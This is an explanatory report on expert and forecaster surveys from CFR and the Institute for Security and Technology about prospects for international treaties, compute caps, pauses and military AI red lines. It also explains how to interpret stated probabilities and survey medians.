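# What experts and forecasters expect of international limits on AI: the survey evidence

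## What the surveys ask and how to read a stated probability

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule agreed among states that restricts the development or deployment of advanced AI. States have long had such rules for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To find out whether informed people expect one for AI, several organisations have questioned foreign policy experts, US national security practitioners, AI researchers, forecasters with strong records and users of a public forecasting site. News reports tend to call all the answers predictions, although some respondents gave a percentage, some ticked a word such as "unlikely", and some said what governments ought to do.

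### International rules on AI in December 2026

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. The closest candidate is a convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its aim, according to the Council of Europe (2026), is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Five states, including at least three Council members, must ratify it before it takes effect, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and one ratification, by the EU. Even in force, the convention would have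 little effect on frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, because its third article exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The EU's own AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest models, but it is the law of one bloc and sets no ceiling on what they may build.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's new AI bodies discuss and report but do not make rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last meeting under the present mandate. A 40-member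 scientific panel informs the dialogue, and its chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that over 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration in September for binding international oversight of frontier models. The same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention, a broad treaty that would settle principles and institutions. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to produce a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The United States is opposed, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward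 global governance". Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, have gone on for thirteen years. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that the latest round ended on 21 November without a mandate for binding rules.

According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so a limit without those two countries would leave most frontier development untouched. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, their only concrete understanding on AI until mid-2026 was a 2024 affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they added a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would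 qualify, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI, but according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he added that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. None of this concerns the training of more capable systems. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

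### Binding rules, compute caps and pauses

A binding rule legally obligates the states that join it. The Council of Europe convention will be binding on its parties if it enters into force. The Biden–Xi affirmation on nuclear weapons is not binding, because a later president could abandon it without breaking any law.

A compute cap is a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, or that an actor may hold. A treaty that banned training runs of more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations would set one. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but developers may exceed it if they take on extra duties. US export controls on advanced chips restrict the computing power available to Chinese companies, but they are not an international limit because the United States imposes them alone.

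A pause is an agreed halt to training more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. An agreement between states on those terms would be a pause. In a slowdown, development continues at a slower pace. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", by which he meant developing AI more slowly while safety work and oversight catch up. A respondent could think a slowdown quite likely and a pause nearly impossible.

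### Five kinds of answer

Helen is an invented respondent who spent her career in arms control. She would like a treaty, but thinks that only a serious accident could bring one about, that this is unlikely, and that the opportunity will be gone if it doesn't happen within ten years. She gives a binding US–Chinese limit on frontier AI a 12% chance of ever happening, with nearly all of that chance before 2036. She receives five questionnaires in the same week.

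| Kind of answer | Question | Helen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | What is the chance that such a limit takes effect by the end of 2035? | 10% |
| Date estimate | If such a limit ever takes effect, in which year will it do so? | 2032 |
| Verbal likelihood rating | How likely is such a limit in the next ten years? | "Unlikely" |
| Score on a scale | How likely is it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely)? | 2 |
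| Preference | Should the two states agree such a limit? | Yes, strongly |

She has not contradicted herself, but a journalist who saw only one of the five forms could write "expert expects AI treaty by 2032", while one who saw only a different form could write "expert doubts AI treaty".

The date estimate is the easiest to misread because the question begins with "if". Helen thinks the limit is improbable, and the year she gives applies only if it arrives. If the organisers had asked for the year by which the limit becomes as likely as not, she would have written "never".

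Verbal ratings have a different weakness, in that people attach different numbers to the same word. Even official definitions differ. The US intelligence agencies' analytic standard defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, while the UN's climate panel defines it as 0 to 33%. Helen's 10% would therefore be "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale but "very unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale. Verbal ratings also often lack a date. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, has described binding international coordination on AI as "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions". That judgement is clear, but readers can't tell whether it means a probability of 1% or 15%, or by what date.

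A score is usually no more exact than a word, although it looks more exact. Helen's 2 out of 5 becomes 40% if one divides 2 by 5, or 25% if one measures how far it lies along the scale from 1 to 5, but she doesn't believe either figure. The steps between points on such a scale may not be equal, so an average of 2.4 in one group and 2.1 in another shows at most which group leans higher.

People's preferences can be the opposite of their forecasts. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and others signed a call for international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, as reported in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The signatures show that they wanted an agreement, but not how many of them expected one. Balakrishnan stated both a preference and a forecast in one speech, saying that he wanted shared international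 rules but thought it too late to call for a halt. A colleague of Helen's might, conversely, consider a treaty a blunder and still give it a 40% chance.

The last of the five, a probability by a date, is the only one that someone can later check against events, and only if the question came with written rules for what would count, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Suppose someone had said early in 2024 that a binding international treaty on AI had a 60% chance by the end of 2026. If signature was the test, the event happened in September 2024, when the Council of Europe convention opened for signature. If the test was entry into force, the convention was still four ratifications short in late October 2026. If the treaty had to restrict frontier development, the convention would not count. The Shenzhen talks raise the same difficulty for any question about a "US–China agreement on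 AI", which a generous judge might already settle as a yes.

### Who the respondents are

"Expert" has no fixed meaning in this field, and survey organisers choose people for their job, publication record or reputation. Foreign policy experts are mostly scholars, think-tank staff and former officials who know how states bargain but may know little about how companies train AI systems. National security practitioners have worked in defence, intelligence or diplomacy and have seen from the inside how a government treats technology it regards as a military advantage. AI researchers know how AI systems are trained but may know little about how states bargain. Those who specialise in AI safety or governance need separate treatment, since many chose the work because they think the danger is serious. That could raise their estimate of what governments will do, or lower it if years of lobbying have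 discouraged them.

Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Each year the team gave the name to about the top 2% of its forecasters, who were usually generalists. The tournament measured accuracy by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, so confident mistakes raise the score much more than small errors. Because the tournament's questions mostly closed within about a year, a good record on them is some reason to trust a superforecaster on AI diplomacy in 2027, but a weaker reason for 2040.

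Metaculus is a forecasting site that anyone can join, and it tracks each user's score. Its users range from professional forecasters to hobbyists, and they choose which questions to answer.

No group has a track record of predicting international limits on AI, because there have been almost no such events to predict. The foreign policy experts can draw on nuclear and chemical treaties, and the superforecasters can draw on how rarely large agreements are reached on time, but both groups have to judge whether AI resembles these older examples.

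### Median, spread and cumulative probability

Organisers usually summarise a group by its median forecast, the middle answer when all the answers are listed from lowest to highest. Unlike the average, the median hardly moves when one person gives an extreme answer. If ten people answer 2% and an eleventh answers 90%, the average is 10% and the median is still 2%.

A common measure of spread, or how far apart the answers lie, is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. If the median is 10%, an interquartile range of 8 to 13% means the group more or less agrees, while a range of 1 to 45% means its members disagree about something basic.

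When respondents fall into two opposed camps, the median can be misleading. Suppose six of eleven respondents give a treaty a 5% chance and five give it a 60% chance. The median is 5%, and a report that gives only that figure will make the group look united in doubt. If one of the six switches to 60%, the median jumps to 60%, while the average rises only from 30% to 35%. The interquartile range is 5% to 60% in both cases. In an evenly split group of ten, the median would be 32.5%, an estimate that nobody in the group gave.

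Such camps may disagree about the world, or they may have read the question differently, with half counting a leaders' statement as an agreement and half requiring a ratified treaty. Readers can usually tell which only from the rationales, the written explanations some organisers collect with the numbers.

The probability that a limit will take effect by a given date is cumulative, meaning it covers the whole period up to that date. If Helen gives 4% by the end of 2030 and 10% by the end of 2035, the 10% includes the 4%, and she is assigning 6 percentage points to the five years in between. Her probability therefore cannot fall as the date gets later. It could fall if the question were whether a limit will be in force on a particular date, because a treaty that began in 2029 and collapsed in 2033 would count at the end of 2030 but not at the end of 2035.

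## The Council on Foreign Relations survey of foreign policy experts

In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asked its members and partner institutes how AI would change the international order by 2035. One question directly concerns international limits: how likely is it that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification, will be in force by 2035? CFR's results text omits the answers. It does report three other results that readers can easily mistake for a forecast of a treaty: a score for how coherent AI governance will be, opinions on who would bring about a binding framework, and reactions to a list of hypothetical events.

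### Who answered

CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and published the results on 30 July. According to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, CFR recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, its worldwide network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal don't give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate the response rate or tell whether people with strong views on AI were more likely to reply. They present the answers as experts' expectations, not as representative of any wider population.

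Of the 362 respondents, 237 answered all four sections of the questionnaire and 119 answered only the first two. The treaty question was in the third section, so it received at most 243 answers, about a third fewer than the governance score in the first section. If the people who stopped early were, for example, less confident in their knowledge than those who continued, the two results describe somewhat different groups.

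About 230 respondents gave optional personal details. Of these, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey therefore includes few or no views from China, although a US–China deal features prominently in it. Of those who answered the age question, 41% were 65 or over and 1% were under 35.

"Foreign policy experts" describes the respondents only loosely. Their main field was international relations or security studies for 28%, AI or computer science research for 17%, and government or multilateral organisations for 13%. By sector, 43% worked in private business, including 10% at AI labs or infrastructure companies. When CFR asked respondents to rate their own knowledge from 1 to 5, 73% gave themselves a 4 or 5 for international relations, but only 39% did for technical developments in AI.

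### The treaty question

In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents judged how likely it was that "a multilateral treaty or convention will be in force" by 2035. The treaty had to place "legally binding obligations on signatories" concerning "the development or deployment of frontier AI systems" and include "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting". CFR's example of such a mechanism was the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Respondents could answer very unlikely, unlikely, neither likely nor unlikely, likely, or very likely.

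This definition is hard to meet. The Council of Europe convention would not count unless it entered into force, because signature is not enough. Even then, someone would have to decide whether it had real verification or enforcement. A treaty modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, which is legally binding but has no inspectorate, would probably not qualify. Neither would a treaty between the United States and China alone, since "multilateral" ordinarily means three or more parties. Yet a verified deal between those two countries would restrain frontier development more than most treaties that did meet the definition, because they dominate AI computing power.

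The test is lenient in other ways. Neither the United States nor China has to join, so twenty medium-sized countries with no frontier developers could bring a qualifying treaty into force. The obligations also don't have to restrict anything. A treaty that required governments to report serious AI incidents and let inspectors audit the reports would be binding, concern deployment and include verification, but companies could still train whatever they liked. A respondent who chose "likely" might have had such a treaty in mind, and would not necessarily expect a compute cap or a pause.

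CFR estimated that respondents would need about four minutes for the 14-question section containing this question, or roughly 17 seconds per question. That is enough time for an informed first reaction but hardly enough to weigh each condition separately.

Brandt and Segal do not report in their text what share of respondents chose each of the five options. They move on to the next question, about who would drive a binding framework. Until CFR publishes the distribution, nobody can cite the survey as evidence that foreign policy experts do or do not expect a verified AI treaty by 2035.

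### The governance score

The nearest substitute is a slider on which respondents placed the state of international AI governance in 2035. In the questionnaire, 0 meant full coherence, in which all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and 100 meant full fragmentation, in which each major country runs its own competing framework. CFR reversed the scale for publication, so a higher score in the results means more coherence. The mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of scores were below 50, and 52% were below 30.

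CFR asked respondents to score how coherent they think governance will be, so the median of 29 is not a 29% chance of common rules. Two people with very different forecasts can give the same score. One may be certain that the major powers will share a few technical standards in 2035 and agree on little else, and so answer 29 while seeing no chance of common, enforced rules. Another may see a 29% chance of complete coherence, which would include such rules, and a 71% chance of complete fragmentation, and also answer 29 when asked for a single best estimate.

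The coherence score also can't replace the missing answers on the treaty, because a respondent could expect either outcome without the other. If forty countries set up an AI inspectorate but the United States and China stayed out, the treaty would exist and the major powers would still have competing frameworks. Someone who expected this could consistently tick "likely" for the treaty and put coherence at 25. Another respondent might expect the United States, China and the EU to adopt much the same safety standards because their companies want to sell in all three markets, with each government enforcing the rules at home. That respondent could put coherence at 70 while thinking a treaty very unlikely.

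The coherent end of the slider combines common rules with the means to enforce them. CFR did not say where to place a world that had the rules but no enforcement. One person might put it at 50 and another at 80, so some of the spread in the answers may come from different readings of the scale.

The median of 29, with fewer answers towards the coherent end of the scale, is still evidence that few respondents expected a comprehensive regime in which the major powers live under common, enforced rules by 2035. These results are weak evidence about narrower agreements. In their summary article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented, which counts a score of 48 the same as a score of 5. The two published shares imply that more than a quarter of respondents scored between 30 and 49, closer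 to the middle of the scale than to its fragmented end. These respondents seem to have expected a mixture of coherent and fragmented governance.

Respondents also rated their confidence in the estimate, from "not confident" to "extremely confident". Brandt and Segal report a high degree of humility among respondents but give no figures.

Respondents were even more pessimistic about national governments. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. This matters for international rules because treaties usually rely on national authorities to apply them to companies in their territory. Respondents also expected different markets and governments to adopt competing standards for the safety and transparency of frontier models.

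### A US–China deal as the likeliest driver

After the treaty question, CFR asked which actor or coalition would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The choices were the United States and its close partners, the EU, a US–China bilateral agreement, a UN-led process, a coalition of states from the Global South, a private-sector initiative that states later adopted, and "other". A plurality chose the US–China agreement. Brandt and Segal don't give the size of that plurality, and with seven options it could be well below half. They add that respondents also expected the EU to be an important driver.

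Like a date estimate, this question is conditional. It asks what would drive a binding framework if one emerged. Helen, the invented arms control veteran who gives a US–Chinese limit a 10% chance by the end of 2035, could readily tick the US–China box, and so could someone who thought a binding framework almost impossible. CFR required an answer and offered no option for people who expected no framework, so they had to choose a driver anyway.

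A small calculation shows how little the answer reveals about the chance of a deal. The chance that a US–China deal produces a binding framework by 2035 is

P(framework) × P(a US–China deal drove it, given that there is a framework).

CFR asked respondents only for the most likely driver of a framework if one comes, so their answers don't show how likely they think a framework is or what probability they give that driver. Suppose a sceptic gives a framework a 2% chance and an optimist gives it 70%, and both think that, if it comes, there is a 60% chance that a US–China deal will have driven it. They would choose the same answer, even though the sceptic's overall probability of a framework driven by such a deal is 1.2% and the optimist's is 42%. The question also doesn't cover a US–China deal that never leads to a wider framework.

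Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect", given relations between the two countries. This is their own judgement and may well be right, but no survey question measured it. Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, took a similar view in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Writing on 24 September 2026, as Trump received Xi in Washington, he judged a deal on AI "extremely unlikely today", though he thought the United States could take steps to make one more likely later. His view is consistent with the survey result, because an agreement can be the most plausible route to a global framework and still be improbable if all the other routes are even less likely.

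At the same meeting, the two governments agreed on the channel for AI incidents and undertook to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The survey had closed more than three months earlier, so its respondents did not know about the channel, the September declaration for binding oversight of frontier models or Singapore's proposal for a framework convention. Some might have raised their estimates had they known, while others might have seen the channel as a sign that the two powers were ready to agree on very little.

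When respondents imagined a binding framework, they most often pictured it growing out of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Much of the public diplomacy of autumn 2026 took place through the United Nations instead.

### How far an accident would shift estimates

In their summary article, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". CFR had asked how much each of seven events would shift the respondent's estimates if it happened within the next three years, not which trigger was most likely. The events were an open-source release matching frontier models, a serious accident or security incident with international repercussions, a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China, the adoption of a binding AI treaty or framework, a coalition of Global South states training its own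 frontier-class models, the nationalisation of a leading AI lab, and large protests against AI.

Respondents rated each event separately, so they never had to choose between, say, an accident and mass protests. They also did not say how likely each event was. Someone who saw a 5% chance of a serious accident within three years, and who would raise her coherence score from 20 to 30 if one happened, is among the 70%. She may well think that any change will have some other cause.

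The treaty item shows why the summary goes too far. More than 70% of respondents also said that adopting a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but they were judging only what would follow if one were adopted. Agreement on that scale therefore doesn't show that experts expect a treaty, or that the accident is the most likely trigger for change.

Most respondents thought a serious accident, if one occurred, would push countries towards more coherent rules, which is consistent with a common view in arms control that governments act only after a scare. Only 9% thought an accident would have minimal consequences. The remaining respondents, up to a fifth of the total, apparently expected an accident to fragment governance further. They might have been thinking of governments that blame each other, hide what went wrong and tighten control over their own developers. Brandt and Segal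 report that more than 60% thought an accident would concentrate frontier capabilities in fewer hands.

Respondents were more divided on the other events. Forty-four percent expected protests to make governance more coherent, while 35% expected them to have minimal effect. Fifty-three percent thought a US–China conflict would fragment governance, and Brandt and Segal point out that it would probably also prevent a bilateral agreement.

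Somewhat under 30% of respondents did not say that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, although that seems almost true by definition. Perhaps they expected the major powers to stay out, or to join and then ignore it. Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. They suggest that these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind and pictured an agreement designed to keep the number of frontier developers small. A treaty that gave all its members access to shared computing power might do the opposite, but CFR did not describe the terms, so respondents had to imagine their own.

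### How many actors will be able to build frontier AI

On CFR's other slider, respondents indicated how many actors they expected to be capable of building frontier systems in 2035, from two or three to dozens. The number matters because a limit is easier to enforce on three developers than on thirty. Respondents split almost evenly, with 46% leaning towards concentration and 54% towards diffusion. Only 10% scored between 40 and 60, so an average would reflect few respondents' views.

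Brandt and Segal attribute the split to incompatible expectations about the technology. They suggest that some respondents expect scaling laws to hold, while others expect new algorithms, chips or kinds of model to make frontier systems cheap enough for many developers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes scaling laws as the predictable rise in a model's performance as its size, training data and computing power increase. If these laws hold, each new generation of models will need more chips, electricity and money, and few organisations will be able to keep up. Segal adds that the leaders would pull further ahead if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

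That explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question on scaling laws to test it. Brandt and Segal mention another possibility in the full results, that respondents understood diffusion in different ways. CFR defined the frontier as the leading edge at the time in question, so "dozens of actors" meant dozens able to build the best systems of 2035. A respondent thinking of free models that match the previous year's best could have moved the slider towards diffusion while agreeing with someone at the other end about who would lead.

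Age made a large difference:

| Age | Respondents | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

With groups of this size, the gap between the two younger ones could easily be chance, but the 29-point gap between the youngest and the oldest is too big for that. Combining the two younger groups gives about 57% for concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion depends on the large number of respondents aged 65 or over. If CFR's membership were younger, the survey might have reported a majority for concentration. Brandt and Segal do not explain why the older respondents differed or break down the governance score by age.

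CFR combined the two sliders into four scenarios. The one most favourable to an enforceable limit is "Regulated Bipolarity", in which governance is coherent and only a few actors can build frontier AI. In "Inclusive Governance", governance is also coherent, but many actors can build it. More than 80% of respondents scored coherence below 50, so fewer than one in five placed the world of 2035 in either scenario. Most of the disagreement over concentration was therefore between people who all expected fragmented governance but differed on whether a few powers would dominate or many would compete.

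Three-quarters of respondents expected AI to give companies and other non-state actors more leverage over states, and nearly 70% thought that frontier labs and large technology firms would gain the most among them. The summary article describes this as a belief that the labs would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, but a group can gain the most without becoming the most powerful. In either case, these respondents expected the companies that a limit would have to restrain to gain power relative to the governments that would have to agree on it.

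## The survey of US national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 specialists in fields such as defence, diplomacy, intelligence and technology policy between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They had more direct experience of government than most of CFR's respondents. A majority wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. IST did not ask how likely such agreements are, and none of its published questions concerns an international limit on training more capable AI systems.

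### Who took part

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 respondents, 87% of whom had worked or were still working for the US government. Those with government experience had a median of ten years' service. Of this group, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals.

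IST developed the questions with input from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting exercises. Two of the survey report's four authors work at the institute. One of them, Bridget Williams, said at the launch event that the institute had found national security practitioners "very difficult to reach in the past" (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

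IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. About a third of those invited completed the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Sixteen participants answered in an interview instead of online.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials who rarely think about AI may hold quite different views. If IST had drawn the 111 respondents at random, a result of 61% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that calculation doesn't account for the bias from recruiting through networks.

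All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey contains no Chinese or European view of an agreement. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The people interviewed may also have leaned towards socially acceptable answers, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think the interviews are unlikely to have changed the overall results much.

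### The funder

The survey is part of the AI Risk Barometer, a project that IST started in October 2025 with the support and partnership of the Future of Life Institute. The institute is the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and it has since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It therefore has an interest in evidence that security officials are worried about AI.

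IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. One of the main results is awkward for a funder that wants international limits, because respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the measures against catastrophic risk. The funder's involvement could still have affected who took part. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) named the Future of Life Institute as the funder six months before the survey opened, and people who shared the funder's concerns may have been more willing to spend 40 minutes on the questions.

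### Arms control for AI-enabled weapons

Most respondents (61%) said the United States should pursue arms control agreements specifically on AI-enabled weapons systems, while 10% said it should not and 17% were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "other", and most of them expressed conditional or qualified support. Counting this support would bring the total to about 70%.

This is a preference, like the last of Helen's five answers. IST asked for numerical probabilities on other subjects, including the loss of human control over AI, but not on arms control. The 61% also does not predict US policy, since the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate at November's UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

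"Arms control agreements" is also a broad term. Supporters might want a voluntary code for military drones, a short US–China text on nuclear command, or a worldwide treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, which a respondent proposed in the comments. The published results do not show how many supporters wanted a binding agreement or which countries they thought should join.

The answers on red lines, uses of AI that respondents would rule out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, give some idea of the content they might favour:

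| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI may not autonomously start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
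| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents agreed most on human control of nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024. Far fewer supported a red line on lethal autonomy, the subject of the UN talks. Since 61% wanted arms control agreements and only 56% chose that red line, at least a few who wanted agreements must have had other weapons or milder rules in mind.

A government can also adopt a red line on its own. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If that became law, it would satisfy many respondents on this point, but it would not be an international limit.

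### Weapons agreements and limits on frontier AI

An agreement on AI-enabled weapons restricts how armed forces may use AI, while a limit on frontier development restricts which systems anyone may build. A treaty requiring a human to approve each drone strike would still let companies train models of any size, and a compute cap on the largest training runs would do little about drones that run on small, cheap models. A respondent could therefore consistently support either one and reject the other. An official who wants the United States to stay ahead in AI might even favour weapons agreements because they would make the competition less dangerous.

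Two other questions come closer to frontier development. One asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, and 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety (12% strongly) and 29% leaned towards speed (2% strongly). Even those who strongly prioritised safety did not necessarily want a pause, since they might have wanted more testing while training continued.

IST also asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise:

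| Kind of system | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, low autonomy | 28% |
| Narrow purpose, high autonomy | 28% |
| Narrow purpose, low autonomy | 22% |
| General-purpose, high autonomy | 10% |

This result is more striking because leading AI companies are working towards systems that are both general and highly autonomous. It suggests that many respondents were uneasy about the direction of frontier development. But people can decline to prioritize something without wanting governments to forbid it, and neither question mentioned an agreement with other countries. Respondents might want American developers to be cautious whatever China does, or only if Chinese developers accept the same restraint.

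In the comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would have moved resources towards arms control measures even if that meant less raw capability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not count how many took each side.

Of the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity section, 93% favoured some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. That figure combines support for US federal requirements, standards for particular sectors and a mixture of the two, so it does not measure support for international regulation.

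### Arms control for AI in nuclear systems

Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, also answered an optional section on how nuclear arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems. They most often chose confidence-building measures designed for AI (72%), followed by red lines or prohibitions on specific uses (62%) and using AI to help verify treaties (59%). Only 26% supported relying on informal norms alone, and 5%, or about two people, thought AI should not be part of arms control.

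Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, such as sharing information or setting up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, distinguishes them from arms control and counts the new US–China AI dialogue among them, because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures, the most popular option in the nuclear section, would therefore not create an international limit. Prohibitions on specific uses could create one if states agreed to them, but the support for prohibitions came from about 25 people who had chosen to answer questions on nuclear weapons.

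The other popular option was using AI to verify arms control treaties. Respondents hoped that AI would improve the monitoring of nuclear weapons, and one thought better monitoring could enable ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A person could support this use of AI without wanting any restriction on AI itself.

### The lack of international norms

Respondents rated several diplomatic and geopolitical risks from AI on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned). The lack of international norms for military AI ranked first, with 66% expressing concern. Average scores for the risks ranged from 2.83 to 3.79.

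More than a third of respondents gave the lack of norms a 5, and nobody gave a 5 to any other risk. This is strange, given that about a hundred people were rating several serious dangers, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't explain it. Respondents may have given a 5 only to the risk they considered worst, or the way IST presented or recorded the question may have produced the gap. The average scores and the 66% are safer to cite than this gap.

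Norms can also be much weaker than treaties. A norm may be only a shared expectation that armed forces will keep a human in charge of certain decisions. Some respondents who worried about the lack of norms may have expected states to agree on them soon, while others may have worried because they saw no prospect of agreement.

### International coordination against catastrophic risk

IST asked how effective various measures would be at reducing catastrophic risks from AI, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents rated model testing and evaluation highest, followed by technical safeguards. They rated international coordination lowest, with answers spread widely across the scale.

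Tkeshelashvili and colleagues publish two sets of percentages for the respondents who gave a 4 or 5:

| Measure | Detailed results | Policy summary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 74% | 79% |
| Technical safeguards | 69% | 74% |
| Operational governance | not stated | 71% |
| International coordination | not stated | 44% |

They do not explain the difference, in the appendices or elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the summary leaves out people who answered "unsure". If 6% were unsure about testing, 74% of all respondents would be about 79% of those who gave a score (74 ÷ 0.94). With 12% unsure about operational governance, its 71% in the summary would be about 62% of all respondents, which would fit its description as a moderate performer. If this explanation is right, somewhat fewer than 44% of all respondents rated international coordination highly.

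Respondents could have rated coordination low for different reasons. One might think that states would cheat on any agreement. Another might expect an agreement to work well but think that states will never reach one. A third might have pictured only conferences and joint statements, since "coordination" covers everything from those to a treaty with inspections. Only the second respondent's score reflects a forecast that states won't reach an agreement, and the published results don't separate that reasoning from the others.

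More respondents favoured weapons agreements (61%) than rated international coordination as effective (44%). If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of respondents supported such agreements without rating coordination as effective. These views can be consistent. Weapons agreements might prevent an accidental war while doing little about, say, terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Officials may also think an agreement worth pursuing even when they expect modest results. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes respondents as sceptical that norms and other diplomatic measures would reduce risk but eager for confidence-building measures.

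### Doubts about design and enforcement

Some of the people who answered "other" on arms control doubted that anyone could design workable agreements or enforce them. Others wanted non-binding norms to come before formal agreements. Better inspection technology might persuade some of the doubters, and those who wanted norms first might accept a formal agreement once states had followed the norms for some years.

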